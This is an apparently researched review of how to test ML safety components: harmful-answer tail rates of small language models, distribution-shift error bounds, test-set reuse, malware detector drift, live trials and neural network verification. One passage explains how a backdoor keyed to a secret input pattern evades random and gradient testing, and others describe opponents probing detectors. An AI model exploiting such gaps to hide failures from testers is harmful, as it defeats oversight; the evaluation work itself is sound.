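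In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked five small language models the same 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. The models' answers vary at random, so a model may refuse a question once and give a harmful answer later. The table gives the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per question | 10,000 answers per question |
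|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look about equally safe in the first column but not in the second. However, an automated judge decided which of the 10,000 answers to each question were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63 percent of questions as failures even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

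Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original. In 500 samples, about 250 answers are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250 / (500 × 5,000), or one in 10,000. In their tests, this method matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

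Importance sampling works only if the altered model can produce every kind of failure the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and testers won't be able to tell from the sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for finite samples, which helps testers decide how many samples they need.

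A related problem is that the worst request in a small test is probably milder than the worst in use, where there are far more requests. To address this, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test request's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent.

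An error of a factor of ten is large, but a forecast that far off is still more useful than an observed rate of zero. Jones and colleagues assume that requests after deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, though they acknowledge that opponents may adapt to the model. Their forecasts account for an increase in the number of requests but not for a change in what those requests contain.

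### When the inputs leave the tested range

There is a general limit on how much a change in inputs can hurt. Let P be the distribution in the test and Q the one in use, and let A be the set of labelled inputs on which the component is wrong. Its error rate is P(A) in the test and Q(A) in use. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference |P(B) − Q(B)| for any set B. Since A is one such set,

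|error rate under Q − error rate under P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, derives a version with separate terms for a change in the inputs and a change in the right answers. The first term is the distance between the input distributions, and the second is the average disagreement between the old and new answers.

The table shows the limit applied to the receiver and the four-mode radar, assuming no two modes produce the same signal. The receiver missed 3.75 percent of signals in the original test.

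| Modes in use | Distance from the test | Highest miss rate the limit allows | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in the test | 0 | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| Mode four up from 5% to 15%, mode one down from 40% to 30% | 0.10 | 13.75% | 7.65% |
| Mode four only | 0.95 | 98.75% | 40% |
| A new fifth mode only | 1 | 100% | Unknown |

For the new mode, the limit is uninformative because no miss rate can exceed 100 percent anyway. The same happens whenever an opponent sends inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test, even if the change is tiny. If every value in the test signals is an even number and the opponent adds 1 to each, the distance is already 1. A small shift in the mix of inputs can also raise the limit far above a low test miss rate. If 2 percent of requests to the filter are of a new kind, its limit rises from 0.1 to 2.1 percent.

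*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the limit over-pessimistic because it allows the component's errors to fall on any set of inputs, even one where that type of classifier is unlikely to make them. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) adds that the distance is hard to estimate from samples. Researchers have derived tighter limits that consider only the errors a given type of classifier can make. But estimating those limits requires samples from Q, which testers don't have before the opponent responds to the component.

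A correctly calculated error guarantee can fail when the inputs change. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, studied detectors that leave an input undecided unless they are confident. The tester uses sample data to pick a confidence threshold, with a statistical guarantee that the error rate among decided inputs will stay below a chosen limit at least 90 percent of the time. In simulations with six groups of inputs, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1 percent of trials when the samples and test inputs came from the same groups. When the samples came from three groups and the test inputs from the other three, the error rate exceeded the limit in 9 to 30 percent of trials.

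Zhou and Wang then tested a detector of AI-generated images with pictures from seven image generators. With an error budget of 20 percent, the error rate always exceeded the budget when the three hardest generators were missing from the sample data, and never did when at most one of them was missing. An opponent would pick the hardest generators. Using the strictest threshold from any group reduced the overruns in the simulations to between 0 and 7 percent of trials, but with a 10 percent budget, the share of inputs the detector decided fell from 62 to 2 percent.

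A claim based on a clean result should state the domain that was tested. Lin and colleagues argue this for deployed systems generally, in a position paper without new measurements. They also want evaluators to state the exposure, or number of opportunities for failure, and how failures are recorded. In their self-driving example, a company whose cars cover more miles will have more crashes to report even if its cars are no less safe. For the language-model filter, a month without a reported breach means little if nobody attacked it or nobody would have noticed a successful attack.

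### Why a failed search proves so little

Random trials put an upper limit on an average failure rate. A search for attacks can only put a lower limit on vulnerability, because the worst input testers find can't be worse than the worst one that exists. If they find attacks on 30 of 100 signals, at least 30 are vulnerable. If they find none, the lower limit stays at zero. Only a proof that covers every permitted input can put an upper limit on the worst case.

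A search can also overstate the risk. Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare to occur in ordinary use, but this objection is weak when an opponent is looking for the same failures.

A component with a backdoor can perform very differently on average and in the worst case. Suppose it fails only when 20 particular bits of its input match a secret pattern. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the pattern and can trigger the failure on the first attempt. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, so 3,000 random trials have a 99.7 percent chance of finding nothing. A gradient search may also miss the failure if the output doesn't change until all 20 bits match.

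Testers can make a somewhat stronger claim by treating attackers as the sample. Suppose they picked 59 attack teams at random from a defined population and gave each the same access and time. If none succeeded, the testers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such teams would succeed under those conditions. But testers can rarely draw a random sample of teams, and a hostile government's specialists probably don't belong to the population testers recruit from.

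Testers should also report average and worst-case scores separately, because they lead to different repairs. Suppose 10,000 requests each have a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer. Sending each request once gives a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful answer. To reduce that risk, engineers have to improve the whole model or limit the number of attempts. If instead one request has a 63 percent chance and the others have none, the total risk is the same, but blocking that request solves the problem.

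### How a test set wears out

All these calculations assume that the component doesn't depend on the test cases. Suppose the filter misses three of the 3,000 requests, and engineers add a rule for each one and rerun the test. The result is now clean, but the miss rate on fresh requests may be almost unchanged, and the limit of 0.1 percent no longer follows.

A component can come to depend on its test set even if nobody sees the test cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that each reported score carries some information about the test data, and developers use that score to decide what to try next. After several rounds, the component partly reflects chance features of that test set.

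In an extreme example, a developer submits 1,000 sets of random yes-or-no answers to a hidden test of 1,000 questions and learns only each set's score. The developer reverses the answers in every set that scored below half, then takes the most common answer to each question across all the sets. The combined answers will score about 79 percent on average, but the same procedure would be right only half the time on new questions.

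Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the developer's access to the test data. It compares a component's scores on the training and test data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often. The proof assumes that the test cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so Thresholdout protects the estimate for P but doesn't account for a shift to Q.

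A simpler precaution is to reveal less about each test, such as only whether the component passed. Ten pass-or-fail results can form at most 2^10 = 1,024 sequences. By the argument of Dwork and colleagues, if any component chosen in advance has at most a one in a million chance of a misleading result, then a component chosen after seeing those ten results has at most a 1,024 in a million chance, or about 0.1 percent.

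Reusing a test set has often done less harm than this theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews a study in which researchers built new versions of established test sets. Accuracy dropped on the new versions, but most of the improvements between models carried over, so overfitting to the old sets was probably not the main cause of the drop. One common explanation for the limited harm is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the previous best score, so they learn little about the test data.

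*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this explanation has limits. A leaderboard that reports the best results under different weightings of several criteria can leak information in every round. In the paper's experiments, richer feedback more often produced a winner that was not the best on held-out data. This matters for safety tests, which commonly report both missed attacks and false alarms.

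A hidden test set still becomes less reliable with repeated use, though more slowly than a public one. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a public competition in abstract reasoning. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Competitions on the platform Kaggle use one part of the test data for live scores and reserve another part, which has not influenced development, for the final ranking.

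The simple formulas become valid again if testers draw fresh cases after engineers freeze the component. If the score drops, testers should check whether the new cases are harder, for instance by running older versions of the component on both the old and new cases, before they attribute the drop to overfitting. If the component faces opponents, testers also need new attacks.

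## What have malware and fraud detectors taught testers about changing opponents?

People who write malicious software or commit payment fraud earn money when a detector fails, and they have been adjusting to detectors for decades. Testers can use dated records of what they sent to train a detector on one year's data and see how it would have performed on the next year's. Most of the public evidence comes from Android. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues note in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) that it is the only malware field with large, dated public collections of both harmful and harmless programs. Banks rarely release comparable records of fraud.

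### How a random split lets a detector train on the future

Researchers often test a detector with ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the data, divide it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Suppose a family of malicious apps, all built from the same code, first appeared in June 2015. After the shuffle, about nine in ten of its variants are in the training data, so the detector easily recognises the rest. A detector trained in May 2015 would have seen none of them.

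*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much malware detectors' scores fall when the detectors are tested on apps newer than their training data. It tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. DREBIN weighs features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls the phone's functions. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that are flagged). With ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

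### Three constraints and a score over time

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three constraints on such tests. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates, because otherwise a detector can tell them apart by the version of Android they were written for. The share of malware in the test must also match its share in real use. The researchers put that share at about 10 percent for Android, after finding estimates from 6 to 18.8 percent.

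The third constraint matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of malicious apps and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. Its F1 is about 0.89 if 90 percent of the apps are malicious, 0.81 if 10 percent are, and 0.42 if 1 percent are. In the time-ordered test, increasing the share of malware to 90 percent in both training and test data raised MaMaDroid's F1 from 0.32 to 0.96.

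To summarise how a detector ages, they calculate its score f in each of N successive periods, usually months, and take the area under the resulting curve:

AUT(f, N) = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. AUT stands for area under time, and a perfect detector has an AUT of 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70. A steady 0.70 gives the same result, so testers should also publish the curve. Over 24 months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, but DREBIN was ahead for the first few months. An owner who retrains every quarter might therefore prefer the detector with the lower AUT.

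### What tests on newer data have changed

Those results come from apps now about a decade old. Later work confirms that scores fall with time, but also finds that the three constraints are not enough for a fair test. Chow and colleagues compared two datasets that satisfy all three and cover the same years. DREBIN's average AUT was 0.88 on one and 0.72 on the other.

Part of the difference probably comes from the app stores used. In the dataset with the higher scores, nearly all the harmless apps came from Google Play and most of the malware came from a malware archive. To test the effect of this, the researchers built datasets in which harmless and malicious apps came from different stores. The best detector scored 0.94, but it scored 0.08 when they swapped the stores in the test data, because it had mostly learned to tell the stores apart.

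The choice of years also affects the score. The detector MalScan, trained on one year and tested on the next, had AUTs of 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83 in four successive pairs of years. A researcher who tried only the last pair would have thought the detector excellent. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck, and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits, which for MalScan are 0.56 and 0.16.

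Chow and colleagues also revise how testers should date an app. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date stored in the app's code, but attackers can change that date, and newer Android development tools remove it by default. Even a correct code date can mislead. Industry partners told Chow and colleagues that old malware still circulates years after it first appeared, so an operator faces a mixture of old and new. The date a store published the app reflects that mixture better. Pendlebury and colleagues had warned that good results on past malware can be misleading. That is true when testing how a detector ages, but a detector that forgets old malware will also fail in use.

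With all these corrections, five detectors had average AUTs between 0.27 and 0.46 on apps from 2021 to 2023. DREBIN's was 0.43, compared with 0.59 on the same malware with fewer harmless apps, where malware made up 42 percent of the data. This difference confirms the old warning about class balance. Few researchers had taken such precautions. Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android datasets, and 40 broke at least three of their five recommendations.

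Scores fall at very different rates on different datasets. *LAMDA* (2025) reports that four common detectors did well on apps from the training period and much worse on later ones, up to 2025, but that scores changed only modestly on an older dataset. On Windows the decline can be slower. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard detector's F1 fell from 0.948 on programs from mid-2023 to 0.905 on programs from the second half of 2024, while the F1 of a new detector that looks up similar code fell from 0.968 to 0.951. A slow decline may mean that a detector is robust, or that it relies on a shortcut that stays the same from year to year, such as the source of the app.

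Testers can't measure these changes without dated data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks are single snapshots, which can't reveal drift no matter how researchers split them.

### Common errors in thirty security papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from four leading conferences for ten common errors, including training on data from the future. Two reviewers examined each paper, and every paper had at least three of the errors. Unrepresentative data affected 90 percent of the papers at least partly, and 73 percent let the detector use information it would not have had in practice. Unsuitable threat models, reliance on laboratory tests alone, and misleading performance measures each affected more than half of the papers. The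 papers discussed only 22 percent of the problems. The reviewers had picked the papers as representative examples, so the percentages are not precise estimates for the whole field.

The reviewers then measured the effect of some errors in four case studies:

- DREBIN found 96 percent of malware when the malware came from Chinese stores and the harmless apps from Google Play, but 85 percent when both came from Google Play. Its accuracy hardly moved, from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, because most of the apps were harmless. One of the five features that counted most towards "harmless" was Google Play's web address.
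- A neural network for finding vulnerable code caught 82 percent of the vulnerable samples. A simple linear classifier with about one eighteenth as many parameters caught 96 percent at the same false-alarm rate, probably because both relied on accidental features of the dataset.
- Two systems that identify programmers from their code lost 48 percent of their accuracy when the researchers deleted unused template code from the test files. After retraining without the templates, the loss was 6 to 7 percent.
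- A rule that flagged unusual rates of network traffic caught 99.6 percent of an attack's packets with one false alarm per thousand harmless ones. A system built from many neural networks caught 88.2 percent. The simulated attack was so conspicuous that the data could not justify the more complex system.

Checking against simple baselines like these takes little effort. If a rule with one feature matches the learned component, the test is so easy that testers can learn little about either from it. Arp and colleagues also consider tests against an adaptive opponent mandatory in security research, and none of the corrections above includes such a test.

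### Setting doubtful cases aside

A detector can refuse to classify an input that looks too unlike its training data, and an analyst can examine the input later. Transcend does this for malware detectors, and *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) improved the method and tested it again. Suppose the detector labels a new app malicious. The method measures how unusual the app is compared with earlier malicious apps, then calculates the share of those apps that are at least as unusual. If only 4 of 200 are, the share is 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05 for malicious apps, the method rejects the decision and quarantines the app. Engineers use earlier data to set a threshold for each class, for example by maximising F1 on the accepted apps while rejecting less than 15 percent.

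The original test of Transcend joined two datasets to simulate drift. By a standard measure, its training and test data were 3.7 times as far apart as in natural drift, which made drifting apps easier to spot. Barbero and colleagues instead trained DREBIN on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, DREBIN became worse than random guessing in under a year. With rejection, two versions of the rejection method kept F1 above 0.8 on the accepted apps for two years. Analysts would have received about 26 rejected apps a day, and DREBIN would have missed all of the malware among them.

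An F1 score calculated only on accepted apps leaves out the apps that the detector quarantined because it could not handle them, so testers should always report the number of quarantined apps alongside the score. An opponent could also fill the quarantine with odd but harmless files to waste the analysts' time.

Rejection generally works less well than these results suggest. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android detectors on apps from 2021 to 2024. For most of them, setting aside the least certain decisions lowered F1 on the rest. The improved versions of Transcend were among the exceptions and raised F1 at every labelling budget tried. The detector with the highest F1 never had the confidence scores that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

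Quarantining unfamiliar apps works only if new malware looks unusual, but malware writers have good reason to make it look ordinary. Herzog and colleagues found that one detector's errors were concentrated among the apps most similar to its training data. A quarantine would miss those errors and instead hold unusual apps that the detector had classified correctly.

### Labels are scarce and arrive late

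The other remedy is to retrain the detector, which requires someone to determine which new apps are malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the effort involved over their two test years. In active learning, analysts label only the apps whose classification is least certain.

| Response each month | Apps labelled | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
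| Quarantine doubtful apps | 0 | 0.717 | 0.280 |
| Label the least certain 1% and retrain | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| Label the least certain 5% and retrain | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| Label the least certain 10% and retrain | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| Label everything and retrain | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

For DREBIN, the first 709 labels brought more than half of the improvement that all 71,988 would have brought. Quarantine was about as effective as those 709 labels, but it held back 10,283 apps that someone would still have to examine. For MaMaDroid, a different quarantine of 3,595 apps made the score worse.

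Retraining slows the decline but doesn't stop it. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), finds that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Herzog and colleagues retrained their ten detectors with up to 400 new labels a month, and F1 still trended downwards for every detector at every labeling budget.

Companies that run detectors publish little about how the detectors' error rates change, but they reveal the scale of the work. Herzog and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky, which observed 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, or 29,200 a year. At that rate, a company could label less than 4 percent of Kaspersky's total in a year, even if it spent no time on harmless apps.

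Labels also change. Researchers usually take them from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that its results take about a year to settle. Researchers can wait that long, but a company that retrains every month can't, so testers who simulate monthly retraining with settled labels again give the detector information from the future. A fair simulation would use the labels as they stood on each retraining date. And if every antivirus program misses a malicious app, the dataset lists it as harmless, so a detector that catches it is scored as having raised a false alarm.

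A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it weeks later. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. Its records are therefore least informative about the payments its old detector flagged as suspicious, which are often the ones a new detector would classify differently.

### What a replay leaves out

The malware in a time-ordered test reflects real adaptation, because its writers had reacted to the detectors of their day. They had not reacted to the detector under test, which did not exist yet, so the test data do not come from that detector's Q(f). Pendlebury and colleagues leave attacks on the detector itself as an open problem, and the studies by Chow and colleagues and by Herzog and colleagues cover only natural drift.

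This can make a replay favour the wrong detector. The more a detector differs from those already in use, the less the replay tests it against opponents who have adapted. As an invented example, suppose most phones use a detector that examines an app's code, and malware authors check their apps against it before release. In a replay, a similar detector catches 80 percent of the malware, and a new one that examines permissions catches 95 percent. Some of the new detector's lead exists only because nobody has yet tried to disguise permissions. If that is easy to do, the new detector might catch only 70 percent a few months after its release, while the older design still catches about 80 percent.

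A replay score is therefore probably an upper limit on how well a detector will perform against opponents who adapt to it. A detector that loses accuracy over time against people who were not trying to evade it is unlikely to do better once they are. The score may be close to actual performance for a small update to an existing detector, or for a product so rare that malware authors ignore it. It is less informative for a military receiver that an enemy deliberately studies. Testers can get a closer estimate by modifying the newest malware in the replay to evade the new detector, while checking that the malware still works.

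An operator with good records can also check how well past replays predicted performance after release. Suppose three earlier releases scored 0.92, 0.90 and 0.93 in replay, then 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 six months after release. The average drop is about 0.13, so if the next release scores 0.94 in replay, the operator might expect about 0.81 after six months. Unlike a replay score, this estimate includes the opponents' reaction. But it is based on only three releases, and it assumes that the next one changes the detector about as much as they did.

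### Trying the detector on live traffic

In a live trial, the detector works on real inputs. The safest kind is a shadow trial, in which the detector records its decisions but does not act on them. This gives testers the true mix of inputs and a realistic false-alarm rate, and opponents learn nothing from it. That also means opponents don't react, so the trial can't measure their reaction any better than a replay can.

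In a limited trial, the operator uses the new detector on a small random share of traffic, say 5 percent, and keeps the old one on the rest. Both detectors face the same opponents at the same time, so differences between months don't affect the comparison. A bank can also let through a small random share of suspicious payments to find out which were honest, if it is willing to bear the losses.

A small trial gives opponents little reason to adapt, however. Suppose the new detector blocks 90 percent of a certain fraud, which the old detector always lets through. If the new detector runs on 5 percent of traffic, a fraudster loses only 4.5 percent of attempts, so a disguise that costs 10 percent of the value of each attempt isn't worth using. After full release, the fraudster would lose 90 percent of attempts without the disguise, so it would be worth using. The reaction measured in the trial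 would therefore be much weaker than the reaction after full release.

A partial release of a new detector can still warn the fraudster. If the old detector would have let all of 100 identical attempts through, the chance that the new one blocks at least one is about 99 percent, and any block reveals that something has changed. The fraudster can then vary the blocked attempt to learn what triggered the block, and find a way to avoid detection before full release. An operator can delay its response, for example by closing accounts in batches some days later. The delay makes it harder to tell which action triggered the response, but it lets the fraud succeed in the meantime.

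Testers could run a shadow trial by having the aircraft's receiver listen to a hostile radar and record what it identifies. If the receiver also triggers the jammer, testers learn whether the countermeasure works, but this also shows the radar's operators which of their modes the receiver can recognise.

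## Can mathematical proof replace testing?

A proof can establish that a component behaves correctly on every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. The most common kind, certified robustness, is a proof that no input change within a stated limit can change the component's output. Random trials can't establish this because they may miss a failure as narrow as the backdoor that needed one 20-bit pattern. But someone has to choose the set, and an opponent can send inputs from outside it. Proof can therefore replace much of the testing inside the set, but testers need other evidence for everything else.

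### A proof for two neurons

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), score = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂.

The component reports a radar if the score is above zero. Testers want to prove that it reports a radar for every x in the range.

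One exact method uses a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions. Testers use it to look for an x in the range that gives a score of zero or less. Each neuron is either off (it outputs zero) or on (it outputs its sum). Once the solver fixes which neurons are on, the score is a straight-line function of x.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Range of x | Score | Lowest score |
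|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| On | Off | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 − x | 0.1 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Off | On | Impossible | – | – |

No case contains a counterexample, which proves the claim. If the constant were 0.49999 instead of 0.6, the component would fail for x between 0.49999 and 0.50001. A run of 3,000 random trials would have a 97 percent chance of missing this failure, but the solver would find it.

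Mixed-integer linear programming answers the same question by minimising the score. It gives each neuron a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron, the constraints are h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ d and h₁ ≤ x + 1 − d. Setting d to 1 forces h₁ = x, and setting it to 0 forces h₁ = 0. The optimiser finds a lowest score of 0.1, at x = 0.5, so testers also learn the safety margin.

Exact methods can be very slow, because 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off. Solvers rule out many combinations at once, but in 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

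Bound propagation is faster. It calculates limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. In the example, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the score can't be lower than 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. This limit is too low to settle the question because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, although h₁ = 1 requires x = 1, where h₂ is 0.5.

Linear bounds avoid some of this by keeping track of x. In this range h₁ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never falls below the line 0.25(x − 0.5). Substituting both lines gives

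score ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5(x − 0.5) = −0.15.

Any slope from 0 to 1, not just 0.25, gives a valid lower line for h₂, and modern verifiers search for the slopes that give the best limit.

When the limit is still too low, the verifier splits the problem into parts, a method called branch and bound. Here it can split at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on. Below that point, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1. Above it, both neurons are on and the score is x − 0.4, which is also at least 0.1, so one split completes the proof. Without splitting, bound propagation may fail to prove some true claims, though any claim it does prove is true if the software is correct.

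### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results of an annual contest between verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. For each question, a verifier must either prove that a network has a given property or produce a counterexample within the question's time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows its results on six groups of these questions.

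| Component | Parameters per network | Questions | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
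| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was VGG-16, a convolutional network with ReLU neurons and 138 million parameters. The permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to all of the image's 150,528 pixel values. Accounts of what verifiers can do that rely on older studies are therefore out of date. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, for example, cites a network of 10,000 neurons from a 2018 study. VGG-16 is still far smaller than a large language model, which has billions of parameters.

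Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU, and the designers had removed the questions that a simple method could answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result deserves some caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other networks, and the designers had removed most of the transformer questions with counterexamples, which would expose a false proof.

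It is unclear whether the malware result is directly useful for security, because Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of the permitted changes. A proof about small changes to a file's numerical representation would give little assurance if a malware author could rewrite the whole program.

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers include some questions whose answers they already know, and they want verifiers to eventually output proofs that separate software can check.

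Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic but networks run on approximate arithmetic. In the two-neuron example, the margin of 0.1 is much larger than the rounding error. A margin of one ten-millionth would be about as small as the error, so the running component might break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The competition's organisers had to fix the software version and the processor type to get repeatable decisions on such borderline cases.

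### Certified and ordinary accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the component's answer is correct and a verifier proves that no permitted change to the input would alter that answer. Developers can raise it by training the network to be easy to verify. The competition included six image classifiers trained this way, which their developer describes as state of the art. For each network, the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Each pixel value has 255 brightness steps.

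| Images and permitted change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
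| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Protecting against larger changes greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, from about 84 to 57 percent on CIFAR-10 when the limit rises from two steps to eight. Few operators would accept a classifier that is wrong on 43 percent of unaltered images in return for a guarantee on 35 percent.

The undecided cases also matter when comparing networks. With a limit of two steps, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many of its images. If all undecided images were safe, the wide network would score about 75 percent and the standard network about 73 percent.

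Certified accuracy still depends on sampling. Each proof covers the images close to one test image, and the 66 percent is an average over 10,000 images from P. If the component receives different kinds of images in use, the share with a valid proof may change.

### Getting a guarantee from noise

Randomized smoothing needs no analysis of the network's internals, so it also works for networks too large to verify. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs f on them, and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation of x barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often f returns each answer.

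Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, and let p be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the most common class for a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues prove that if p is above one half, g gives the same answer for every perturbation δ with a norm smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

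The proof resembles the Neyman-Pearson lemma used in radar detection. Among all classifiers that return the top class with probability p at x, the one whose probability falls most when the input moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R, so the same is true of every other classifier in the set.

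Nobody can calculate the probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many fall in that class. From the count they calculate a lower bound on the probability with 99.9 percent confidence. If the bound is one half or less, they issue no certificate.

Suppose about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies of a radar signal fall in the top class, which gives a bound of 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the signal has a norm of 10, the certificate covers every perturbation whose power is at most (0.64/10)², or 0.4 percent, of the signal's power, which is about 24 dB below the signal.

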